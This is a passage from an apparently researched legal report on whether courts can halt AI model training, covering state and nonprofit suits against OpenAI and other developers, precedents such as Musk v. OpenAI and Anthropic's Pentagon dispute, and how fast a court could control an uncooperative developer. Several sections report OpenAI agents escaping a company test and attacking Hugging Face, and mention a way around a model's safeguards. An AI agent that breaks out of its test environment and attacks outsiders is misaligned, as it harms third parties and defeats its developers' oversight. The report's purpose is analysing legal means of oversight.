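The case for nuisance is stronger against OpenAI than against a gun maker because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can change it at any time. The case is stronger still when OpenAI's own agents attack an outsider during a company test. Nobody else's choice comes between the company and the harm, so the attack resembles pollution escaping from a factory. California's focus on testing therefore looks easier to defend than Florida's focus on conversations.

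California's unfair-competition law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, such as the law against computer intrusion. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. The attorney general seems to have this approach in mind, because he argues that the public harm from OpenAI's tests may exceed the benefits of developing the technology.

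Judges can issue injunctions under this law, and the attorney general can collect civil penalties. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages, so the nonprofits are essentially asking for a court order.

In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the Highlands County judge agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Uthmeier would lose his claims for defective design and failure to warn. He could still win on deceptive marketing, but that claim supports an order about advertising much better than one about training.

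A Florida appeals court recently refused to overturn a ruling that let the state proceed with a similar suit, which accuses Meta of harming children (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*). The court refused because Meta had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, so Uthmeier cannot cite the decision as approval of the state's legal theory.

### Speculative harm

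The developers' most obvious objection is that the worst harm, human extinction, may never happen. Extinction would be irreparable, but no plaintiff can prove at a hearing that it is likely. The incidents of 2026 did happen, but a judge could decide that the harm they caused was not irreparable, because Hugging Face can sue for its losses.

The plaintiffs therefore have to connect the two. They can argue that agents that escape a test and attack outsiders show that OpenAI cannot contain the models it already has, and that a more capable model would do greater damage. This inference is reasonable, but OpenAI could answer that it has since corrected the particular mistakes, and the judge would then have to decide which side's experts to believe.

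In the Jupiter case, Judge Ali treated exposure to a risk as a harm in itself, but a judge in Highlands County or San Francisco would have no presidential finding or federal statute to rely on.

State courts offer the plaintiffs some help, because *Winter* governs only federal courts. California judges weigh both the likelihood of success and the harm to each side, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This is close to the sliding scale that Ginsburg wanted. When a government asks a California court to stop a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. Florida appeals courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government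 enforces laws that protect public health or safety.

The Florida and California attorneys general therefore have a better chance than they would in federal court. The nonprofits benefit from California's sliding scale but not from its presumption in favor of governments.

### The executives' own warnings

The plaintiffs' best answer to the charge of speculation is that the companies' leaders have given similar warnings. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, warning that AI could destroy civilization. Uthmeier pointed out in his June complaint that OpenAI had released ChatGPT while acknowledging that AI might cause human extinction. By September he was relying on Altman's recent support for slowing down. The state's lawyers wrote in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses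 had his sailors do so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

These statements are useful evidence. Courts usually exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but a plaintiff may use a defendant's own words against it. A developer would also look foolish if it told a judge that a danger its chief executive had publicly described did not exist.

The executives' statements prove less than the plaintiffs need, though. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is alarming, but an executive who gives that estimate is also saying that catastrophe probably won't happen. In the nonprofits' suit, the rule about a party's own words also means that Amodei's warnings count mainly against Anthropic and would not bind Google or Meta. Executives who call for a slowdown generally want it to apply to their competitors too. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company would work with states on policies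 that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. A defendant can agree to an injunction, and the judge can then enforce it like any other. If Altman refused, he would not lose any legal defense, but the judge might give less weight to OpenAI's complaints about the burden of an order.

### Who may sue

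Standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the case, is not a serious obstacle for the states, because their laws authorize the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf. The nonprofits have more to prove, because since 2004 California's unfair-competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property as a result of the practice they are challenging.

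The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time and money to respond to the practice. Resources spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. A group that has spent money warning parents about chatbots might qualify, but it would have to link its spending to each of the five companies. The nuisance claim is harder for the nonprofits because a private plaintiff must usually show an injury different from the public's, and a danger to all of humanity affects them in the same way as everyone else.

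The nonprofits would have a harder time proving standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot establish standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. If a developer removed the case to federal court and the judge found that the nonprofits lacked standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court in San Francisco. The nonprofits could continue there, but they would have lost weeks or months, as Florida did.

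### One state's court and work in another

All five OpenAI companies that Uthmeier sued have their principal offices in San Francisco, and Altman lives in California. Uthmeier argues that the Florida court has authority over them because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state and earns OpenAI millions of dollars there each year.

That argument works well for ChatGPT's conversations with Floridians but less well for training done elsewhere, because a state court's power over an out-of-state company usually extends only to claims connected with what the company does in that state. Uthmeier would have to show that training a new model endangers people in Florida in particular. He could point out that a hacking agent can attack a Florida hospital as easily as a Californian one, but the incidents he cites seem to have mostly affected targets outside Florida.

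If the court has authority over OpenAI, it can order the company to act anywhere. The judge would still hesitate to forbid work that other states permit. A ban on offering new models to Floridians would be easier to justify, and OpenAI could obey it while continuing to train them.

Separate suits could also produce conflicting orders. Florida and the eight other states could each define a safe model differently. Because a limit on training affects the model everywhere, the developer would have to follow the strictest order. A single judge could then in effect set the rule for the whole country, without residents of the other states having any say.

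The suits in San Francisco largely avoid this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the city, and Google and Meta are based nearby. A California judge would be regulating local companies, even if much of their computing takes place elsewhere.

### Free speech

OpenAI can also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, and that banning a company from building a model suppresses the model's future output. In one of the Florida State University suits, the plaintiff, whose husband died in the shooting, has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

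The First Amendment defense is strongest against Uthmeier's request to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language, because that order would dictate the words the chatbot may use. It is weakest against his request about misleading safety claims, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

A halt to training falls somewhere between them. A plaintiff would argue that training is an industrial process and that a restriction aimed at hacking has nothing to do with any idea a model might express. Breaking into a computer is not protected speech, even though an agent does it by writing code. A developer would reply that courts have protected the means of producing speech as well as the speech itself. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. If a judge accepted that comparison, the plaintiff would need strong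 evidence that a narrower order could not prevent the harm. California's challenge to unsafe testing would meet that requirement more easily than the nonprofits' demand for a complete stop.

### Vagueness

Apple spent 15 months exploiting an injunction's failure to mention commissions. An order that used the wording reported from these lawsuits would be even more open to dispute.

Florida's proposed ban on "new AI models" without "third-party approved safety guardrails" would require a judge to decide which changes create a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and it also adjusts existing models using conversations with users. The judge's order would also have to name the third party, set the standard for approval, and specify what happens if nobody suitable accepts the job.

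The eight states' proposal is even harder to apply. People disagree about human values, and researchers have no accepted test that would prove a model shares them. "Self-improving" could mean a model that redesigns itself without help, or one that writes some of the software its developers use to train the next version. OpenAI might deny having the first kind and object that the second definition covers most of its work. If no developer could satisfy the condition, the order would amount to a permanent ban.

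The plaintiffs can answer that the judge does not have to adopt their wording. An order could forbid OpenAI to start any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power until a named evaluator has inspected the test environment and filed a report. Engineers would understand that order, but it would miss dangerous work below the threshold, and the court would still need a way to verify compliance, as Patel did with Napster's filters.

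### Whether judges should decide

Even a judge who thought the danger was real might prefer to leave the decision to legislators. Requiring approval before each new model would amount to a licensing system. A legislature creating one would hear from many interests, apply the rules to every developer and give the work to a specialized agency, while a judge hears only from the parties and can bind only the companies in the case. For this reason, California courts sometimes decline to decide unfair-competition claims that would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy.

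A developer could add that the federal government has decided against large-scale AI regulation. Hindustan Times reported that the Trump administration made that decision because it fears falling behind China. A judge does not have to defer to a policy that Congress has not enacted, but *Winter* shows that courts give national security claims considerable weight when they assess the public interest.

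The nonprofits answer that it is also a policy for courts to do nothing, because it leaves each developer to judge the safety of its own work. They argue that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". History gives them some support, since judges applied nuisance law to factories and mines long before legislatures created environmental agencies. The US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance suit over greenhouse gases in 2011 because Congress had already given the problem to the Environmental Protection Agency. No federal agency has comparable power to license AI models, so the same reasoning would not defeat these cases.

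This answer is stronger for an order that deals with a proven failure than for a general halt. Judges regularly order companies to stop a dangerous practice until they have fixed it, but few trial judges would want to decide in a preliminary ruling whether five companies should keep developing a technology at all.

### What OpenAI's pause changes

After Florida filed its motion, Pusateri said that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. A company usually cannot end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct the plaintiff complains about, because it could start again once the case was over. In federal court, a defendant that wants a case dismissed because it has stopped must show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. OpenAI would have trouble showing this, since it has said it intends to resume.

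To get an emergency order, Uthmeier has to show that Floridians will be harmed before trial. A model that OpenAI is not training cannot harm anyone, so a judge may reasonably decide to wait. The pause also lets OpenAI present itself as responsible at no legal risk, because a court cannot hold it in contempt for ending a voluntary pause.

But the pause makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a court-ordered halt would cause it hardship. A company that has already stopped loses little if a court orders it to stay stopped, and it can no longer claim that a halt is impossible. However, the pause covers only OpenAI's most capable models, OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient, and the other four developers in the nonprofits' suit are unaffected. Outsiders also could not easily check whether OpenAI had paused. On October 6, after OpenAI had announced the pause, The Blaze still reported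 that the development of frontier models "continues unfettered".

The judge could use the pause to issue a much narrower order than Florida requested. It might require OpenAI to give the state 14 days' notice before it resumes training and to describe the safeguards it has added. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that such an order caused serious harm, and Uthmeier would have time to ask for a hearing before training resumed.

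## Orders courts have granted and refused in AI cases

No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to stop training a model, but judges have ruled on other urgent requests in AI cases. In 2025, a federal judge in New York made OpenAI save conversations that its users expected it to delete, and another in California refused Elon Musk's request to freeze the company's restructuring. In 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one user's account locked, four days after a woman sued. Anthropic won an order against the federal government 17 days after suing.

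### One user's account

The woman, who sued anonymously, claimed that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) summarizes her complaint. The chatbot allegedly wrote false clinical reports that portrayed her as dangerous, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down, but an employee decided the next day that this was a mistake. Prosecutors later charged the ex-boyfriend with four felonies. He was unfit to stand trial, and a mental health facility released him because of what the complaint calls a procedural failure by the state.

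OpenAI suspended the account on April 8, 2026, and the woman sued the next day. On Monday, April 13, Judge Harold Kahn held an emergency hearing and issued a TRO. OpenAI had to keep the account locked until May 6, when he would consider a longer injunction. It also had to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers by April 17.

This order was easy to grant because the woman could name the person she feared, and OpenAI lost nothing by keeping an account locked that it had already locked. The order still helped her. OpenAI had reversed a suspension of the same account before, and restoring access again after Kahn signed the order would have put the company at risk of contempt.

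As Bloomberg Government describes the order, it covered only the man's account, so he might still have opened another or used a different company's chatbot. The chat logs may have been more useful to the woman because they would help her prove her case, and OpenAI had only four days to produce them.

### Everyone's deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted to search users' conversations for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, and the publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

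Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in Manhattan supervising the exchange of evidence before trial, raised the problem with OpenAI's lawyers at a conference in January 2025. On May 13, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until she decided otherwise. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

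The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, and many businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data at all.

OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its promises to users, might conflict with European privacy law and would take a lot of engineering work. It also argued that the publishers were only guessing that infringing users deleted more chats than other users did. One user tried to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance program. Wang answered that a private company would hold the data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit.

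Wang refused to reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26. OpenAI had to obey it during these challenges because no court had stayed it. Its duty to save new chats ended on September 26, after 136 days, under an agreement with the publishers that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, and data from accounts the publishers had identified.

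The publishers got this order without satisfying the four-part injunction test, because judges have separate powers to protect evidence. The order let OpenAI keep selling ChatGPT as before. Much of the burden fell on users, who were not parties to the case and mostly had no say.

It is unclear how much the emergency order helped the publishers. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. But those conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they included none of the chats saved under the emergency order. A preservation order could be more useful to someone suing over a dangerous test, since the developer's logs might be the only record of what its agents did.

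### Musk's request to freeze OpenAI's restructuring

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. On August 5, 2024, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He claimed they had taken his donations on the promise of running a charity and then built a business to enrich themselves. On November 29 he asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it 95 days later, on March 4, 2025, eight weeks before she held Apple in contempt.

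The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains why the judge denied Musk's motion. Musk had made four requests, some jointly with xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director.

| What Musk's side wanted to forbid | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| Agreements that OpenAI's investors would not fund competitors | The main evidence was three news articles. No investor confirmed them, Altman denied the claim in a sworn statement, and xAI had raised over $11 billion anyway. |
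| Overlapping board members at OpenAI and Microsoft | The two people involved had given up their OpenAI seats months before Musk added this claim. |
| Converting OpenAI to a for-profit company or transferring its important assets | She considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. |
| Deals with companies in which a defendant had a financial interest | California law lets only certain people bring this claim, and neither Musk nor Zilis was one of them. |

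The third request mattered most. Musk had given more than $44 million, but he had no contract or gift document that set conditions on the money. He relied on emails, including one from September 2017 in which he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

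Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if the donations had created a trust, the rest of the injunction test would favor Musk. Preventing a breach would serve the public, and keeping OpenAI's corporate form unchanged until a quick trial would not be unfair. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does irreparable harm. But she refused to grant the order because it was so uncertain whether a trust existed.

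Another judge might have decided differently on the same findings. The Ninth Circuit appeals court still allows a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can win an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and irreparable harm is likely. But Musk had weakened his own position the week after the hearing, when he and a group of other buyers offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The offer made it harder to believe that any transfer of those assets would do irreparable harm.

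The ruling on overlapping directors could matter to later plaintiffs. A defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping its conduct. But Gonzalez Rogers held that a plaintiff who sues after the conduct has ended must show from the outset that the conduct is about to resume, so this rule does not help them. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026, after OpenAI announced its pause, could face that argument in federal court. They would have better evidence than Musk did, because OpenAI has said it intends to resume training.

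Musk and Zilis had asked California's attorney general to let them bring the self-dealing claim in the state's place. He had turned Musk down by mid-April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

### The trial, and the attempt to remove Altman

Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk an autumn 2025 trial on the charity claims, because she expected the whole case to take until 2027 or 2028. The trial opened in late April 2026. By then OpenAI had finished its restructuring with the agreement of California's attorney general, so Musk had to ask the judge to undo it.

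In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed on April 7, Musk (2026) also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. OpenAI, its executives and Microsoft would have had to return their gains to the charity. Musk also requested an order holding OpenAI to "safety-first AI development", and the judge could have used her contempt power over any future product release that affected that commitment. This request came closer than anything else in the case to putting a court in charge of which AI models a company could offer.

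The notice describes receivership as an ordinary remedy when a charity's trustees betray the public, but Musk did not list it among the orders he wanted. He cited a 2018 California case in which a court removed a charity's directors and appointed a receiver. The state brought that case against veterans' charities, so it offers limited guidance about a private suit against a company worth $852 billion.

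OpenAI (2026) accused Musk of "sandbagging" it with "extravagant new remedies" on the eve of trial. It pointed out that in his January filing he had named only one remedy, the repayment of more than $100 billion. But Musk had also written in that filing that he planned to seek an injunction if the jury found a defendant liable.

The judge never had to choose among these remedies. On May 18, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Schrager wrote in the legal newspaper Daily Journal that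 news of the verdict interrupted the hearing on remedies, an hour into testimony from Musk's first expert.

The case therefore left open whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, and whether a court could have removed them for it. Musk probably would have had little chance of winning even if he had sued in time. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* described the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of the state officials who had approved the restructuring. She had also made clear that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

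Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyer substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. On July 1 she appointed a mediator for his remaining claims, including the antitrust ones, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk's suit took 651 days to reach a verdict, and he lost because he had sued too late. Someone who waits to see whether a developer will keep its safety promises could also miss the deadline, but if they sue early they may not have enough evidence for an injunction, as Gonzalez Rogers' 2025 ruling illustrates.

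### Anthropic's case against the government

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its chatbot, Claude, ran on classified military networks. The company refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products.

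Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. According to Mint, it was the first American company to be publicly designated this way, and military contractors such as Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the law assigns disputes under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit appeals court. Anthropic filed the other case in San Francisco on March 9. Judge Rita Lin held a 90-minute hearing on March 24 and granted a preliminary injunction on March 26.

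Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking publicly about the limits it wanted on AI, and that the measures would severely harm its finances and reputation. The Pentagon said it should be able to use Claude in any way it considered lawful. Its concern was reasonable, because a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that the supplier will not restrict it in the middle of an operation.

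Lin blocked both the designation and Trump's directive to every federal agency. AP reported that she found the measures arbitrary and thought they could "cripple Anthropic". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and wrote that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from switching to another supplier.

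This limit made the order easier to defend. In *Winter*, Chief Justice Roberts deferred to naval officers about how to train sailors. Lin did not have to second-guess any military judgment, because the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its own systems. She also delayed the order for a week, which gave the government time to ask a higher court to suspend it.

In August the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic again. It set aside the designation because that statute defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The injunction is now permanent.

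### The case Anthropic lost

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, about 200 days after Anthropic challenged it. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The statute does not require a bad motive, so the court could accept that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still rule against it.

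ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Katsas had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions because the two statutes are worded differently. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process arguments. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

This reading of "manipulate" is very broad, since every software company decides what its product will and won't do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions it dislikes. The best argument for the ruling is that the military loses a function it needs whatever the supplier's motives. But the evidence of danger was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could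 alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals the court cited.

Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation remains in force. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies can still buy Claude.

A court can protect an AI developer from the government about as quickly as it can restrain the developer. If an administration tried to shut down a developer by announcement, without clear statutory authority, a court could enjoin the shutdown within three weeks. Neither of Hegseth's designations stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to private customers. A government order to stop training would do a developer more damage, so the developer could more easily show irreparable harm.

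The government had more success where Congress had given it broad powers, and the same was true in its case against the owner of Jupiter Systems. The second designation stayed in force while Anthropic challenged it, so the delay hurt the company.

### Which orders came quickly

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted | Time to a ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman v. OpenAI | Keep one account locked | 4 days from the suit | Granted |
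| Anthropic v. government, San Francisco | Suspend one designation and a ban across all agencies | 17 days from the suit | Granted |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Freeze the restructuring, and three other orders | 95 days from the motion | Refused |
| Publishers v. OpenAI | Save users' deleted chats | About four months from the January conference | Granted |
| Anthropic v. government, Washington | Cancel the other designation | About 200 days from the challenge | Refused |

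The narrowest order came fastest, but breadth alone does not explain the results. Lin's order applied to every federal agency and took less than three weeks, and Wang's affected hundreds of millions of people. Like Kahn's order, each preserved or restored a recent state of affairs, and the defendant could obey without permanently giving up anything.

Granting Musk's request to freeze the restructuring would also have kept things as they were, and Gonzalez Rogers saw nothing unfair in that. She refused because his claim depended on what people had meant in emails up to ten years old, which she could not settle without hearing witnesses. Lin, by contrast, could read the government's reasons in its own posts and formal documents, and the main dispute was whether the law allowed what the government had openly done.

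Five rulings are too few to prove a rule, and OpenAI had locked the account before Kahn ordered it to. Still, the requests to halt AI development look more like Musk's case than Anthropic's, because they depend on disputed predictions about what future models will do. The plaintiffs would probably get a faster answer if they first asked a judge to order OpenAI to preserve and hand over its records of the July attack on Hugging Face.

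## How fast a court could control an uncooperative AI developer

Some courts have acted against a company on the day of the request, and others have taken more than a year. The table shows how many days the court took in each of eleven cases. One case involves Bollinger Motors, an electric-truck company. In March 2025, Robert Bollinger, who had lent the company $10 million, asked a federal judge in Michigan to appoint a receiver.

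| Case | Request to first order | Order to compliance | Request to new management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal strike, 1946 | Same day | 19 days | Not sought |
| Martin Armstrong's companies, 1999 | Same day | Never complete | Same day |
| Napster, 1999–2001 | 233 days | 340 days | Not sought |
| Apple, 2020–2025 | About 390 days | About 1,330 days | Not sought |
| FTX, 2022 | No order needed | No order needed | Under 3 days |
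| Twitter, 2023 | 5 days | 2 days | Not sought |
| DEBT Box, 2023 | 2 days | No refusal reported | 2 days |
| Bollinger Motors, 2025 | 45 days | No refusal reported | 45 days |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Same day | At once at head office, not yet in China | At most 12 days |
| One ChatGPT account, 2026 | 4 days | Already complied | Not sought |
| Jupiter Systems, 2026 | 106 days | 1 day | 106 days |

For Napster and Apple, the count starts with the lawsuit. For Twitter, it starts with the government's contempt request, and for FTX, it starts when the company's outside lawyers learned of its financial trouble. Napster's 340 days end on July 1, 2001, when the company switched off downloads.

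### Why the times differ

Most of the quickest orders rested on settled law. Securities regulators regularly ask judges to freeze the assets of suspected frauds, so the judge in Armstrong's case only had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The record companies needed 233 days partly because no court had decided what a service like Napster owed them. But courts can be slow even under a strong statute. In the Jupiter case, the President had already found a threat, and the judge could not review that finding. Getting a receiver still took 106 days, because the statute set no deadline for the court.

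A company's consent saves more time than any statute. Sam Bankman-Fried signed over control of FTX without a hearing, and OpenAI had locked the user's account before a judge ordered it to. A court would not have this shortcut with a developer that refused to cooperate.

When the two sides disagree about the facts, a judge has to hear witnesses, which takes time even if the evidence turns out to be one-sided. In *Bollinger v. Bollinger Motors, Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge Terrence Berg's opinion describes a company that owed more than $20 million to suppliers and landlords, had lost access to its factory, and had sold about four trucks that year. Its board had not met since July 2024. Yet at a first hearing, a week after the emergency request, Berg decided that the plaintiff had not proved enough. He heard witnesses on May 7, when the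 company's own lawyer conceded that the evidence about its finances was accurate, and he appointed a receiver the next day. A hearing in which experts disagree about what a half-trained AI model will be able to do would probably take longer, because no simple record like a bank balance could settle the question.

Outsiders can speed up the enforcement of an order or prevent it. An American bank that learns of an asset freeze will usually block the account at once. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary has ignored the Dutch court's appointees for more than a year, with its local managers and the Chinese authorities on the owner's side.

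Appeals caused the longest delays. The first injunction against Napster was on hold for 199 days before the appeals court ruled, and the one against Apple for about 25 months. Higher courts can move much faster when they see an emergency. In June 1971 the government sued The New York Times to stop it from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later.

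### A training run the government wants to stop

Suppose a solvent American developer is training a new model. The federal government concludes that the model will be dangerous and demands that the developer stop. The developer refuses, contests every order and obeys only under pressure, but it does not hide from the courts. The estimates below take the time for each step from an actual case.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
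|---|---|---|---|
| Find a legal basis and sue | 3 days (coal strike) | 71 days (Iowa and OpenAI) | 684 days (Jupiter) |
| Obtain a TRO | Same day (coal strike) | Refused | Refused |
| Notify the company and its cloud providers | Same day (coal strike) | 2 days (Twitter) | 8 days (Twitter) |
| Obtain a preliminary injunction | No added delay, since the TRO is in force | 17 days (Anthropic) | 233 days (Napster) |
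| Deal with a request for a stay | No delay (Twitter) | 7 days (Anthropic) | 199 days (Napster) |
| Enforce the order through contempt | 7 days (Twitter) | 16 days (coal strike) | About 470 days (Apple) |
| Install a receiver | 2 days (DEBT Box) | 45 days (Bollinger) | 106 days (Jupiter) |
| Estimated total | 12 days | 158 days | About 1,700 days |

These totals are rough estimates, not forecasts, because they draw on unrelated cases and some steps could overlap. The fast total assumes that everything goes right for the government, and the slow one that everything goes wrong. The middle total is the most useful, but almost half of it is time before anyone sues, which depends on how well the government has prepared.

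Most companies would give in before a judge replaced their managers. On the fast estimate, the developer is under a binding order on day 3, and contempt forces it to stop the run on day 10. On the middle estimate, the injunction takes effect on day 97 and the run stops on day 113.

### Finding a legal basis

The government sued John L. Lewis three days after he announced the end of his union's agreement, but the government was operating the mines and had signed that agreement itself. It has no such relationship with an AI developer. No federal statute appears to let an agency forbid a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

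The closest thing to a federal halt so far happened in June 2026, and no court was involved. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, according to Anthropic's account as reported in Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), the government issued an export-control directive requiring the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed that this justified the directive, but disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and customers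 regained access the next day.

The directive took effect within a day because Anthropic obeyed it. It governed who could use two finished models. A similar directive might disrupt a training run by excluding foreign researchers, but a company with enough American staff could continue the run. If the company ignored the directive, the government would need a court to enforce it.

The Justice Department could try to sue without a statute authorizing the suit. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railway strikers led by Eugene Debs, reasoning that the government may sue to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. Hacking by an escaped AI agent might fit that reasoning, but training a model by itself fits it poorly. Seizing the developer by presidential order would be even riskier legally. President Truman seized the nation's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent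 a strike, and 55 days later the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

States have broader laws, but they have used them slowly. On August 4, 2026, Iowa's attorney general wrote to OpenAI about the July attack on Hugging Face, and 71 days later Iowa joined the other states that were suing. A government that prefers to negotiate can take far longer. Officials first contacted Jupiter 684 days before they sued.

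### From the emergency order to a receiver

To get a TRO, the government would need sworn facts about the run itself, such as how the model had behaved in tests and how soon it would be finished. Most of that evidence would be inside the company, and the DEBT Box case gives judges a reason to distrust an agency's account of an emergency. The middle estimate therefore assumes that the judge refuses a TRO and schedules an early hearing.

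The government would have two advantages at that hearing. First, a short halt does limited damage. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, so engineers can stop a run within minutes and later resume from the last saved version. The developer would lose paid computing time and some of its lead over competitors, which could be expensive but would not destroy the work. Second, the national security argument that defeated the plaintiffs in *Winter* would support the government's request for the order.

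The government could email the order to the developer's lawyers and to each firm that rents computers to the developer. Notice can still be slow to reach the right people. Prosecutors took two days to serve Twitter with a warrant, and its lawyer didn't learn of it until the eighth day.

To avoid contempt, a cloud provider could suspend the developer's account within minutes, but this might also cut off businesses and hospitals that use the developer's existing models. The order should therefore identify the computers used for training, but the government may not know which ones they are. If a developer owns its data centers, no outside provider could switch off the machines against its wishes.

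If the order forbade only "training", the developer might describe its next step as testing, or as adjusting an older model. An order to switch off listed computers and file proof by a stated hour would be easier to enforce, because the government could show in an afternoon that the company had missed the deadline.

The receiver is the hardest step to justify. Berg's opinion lists what judges consider:

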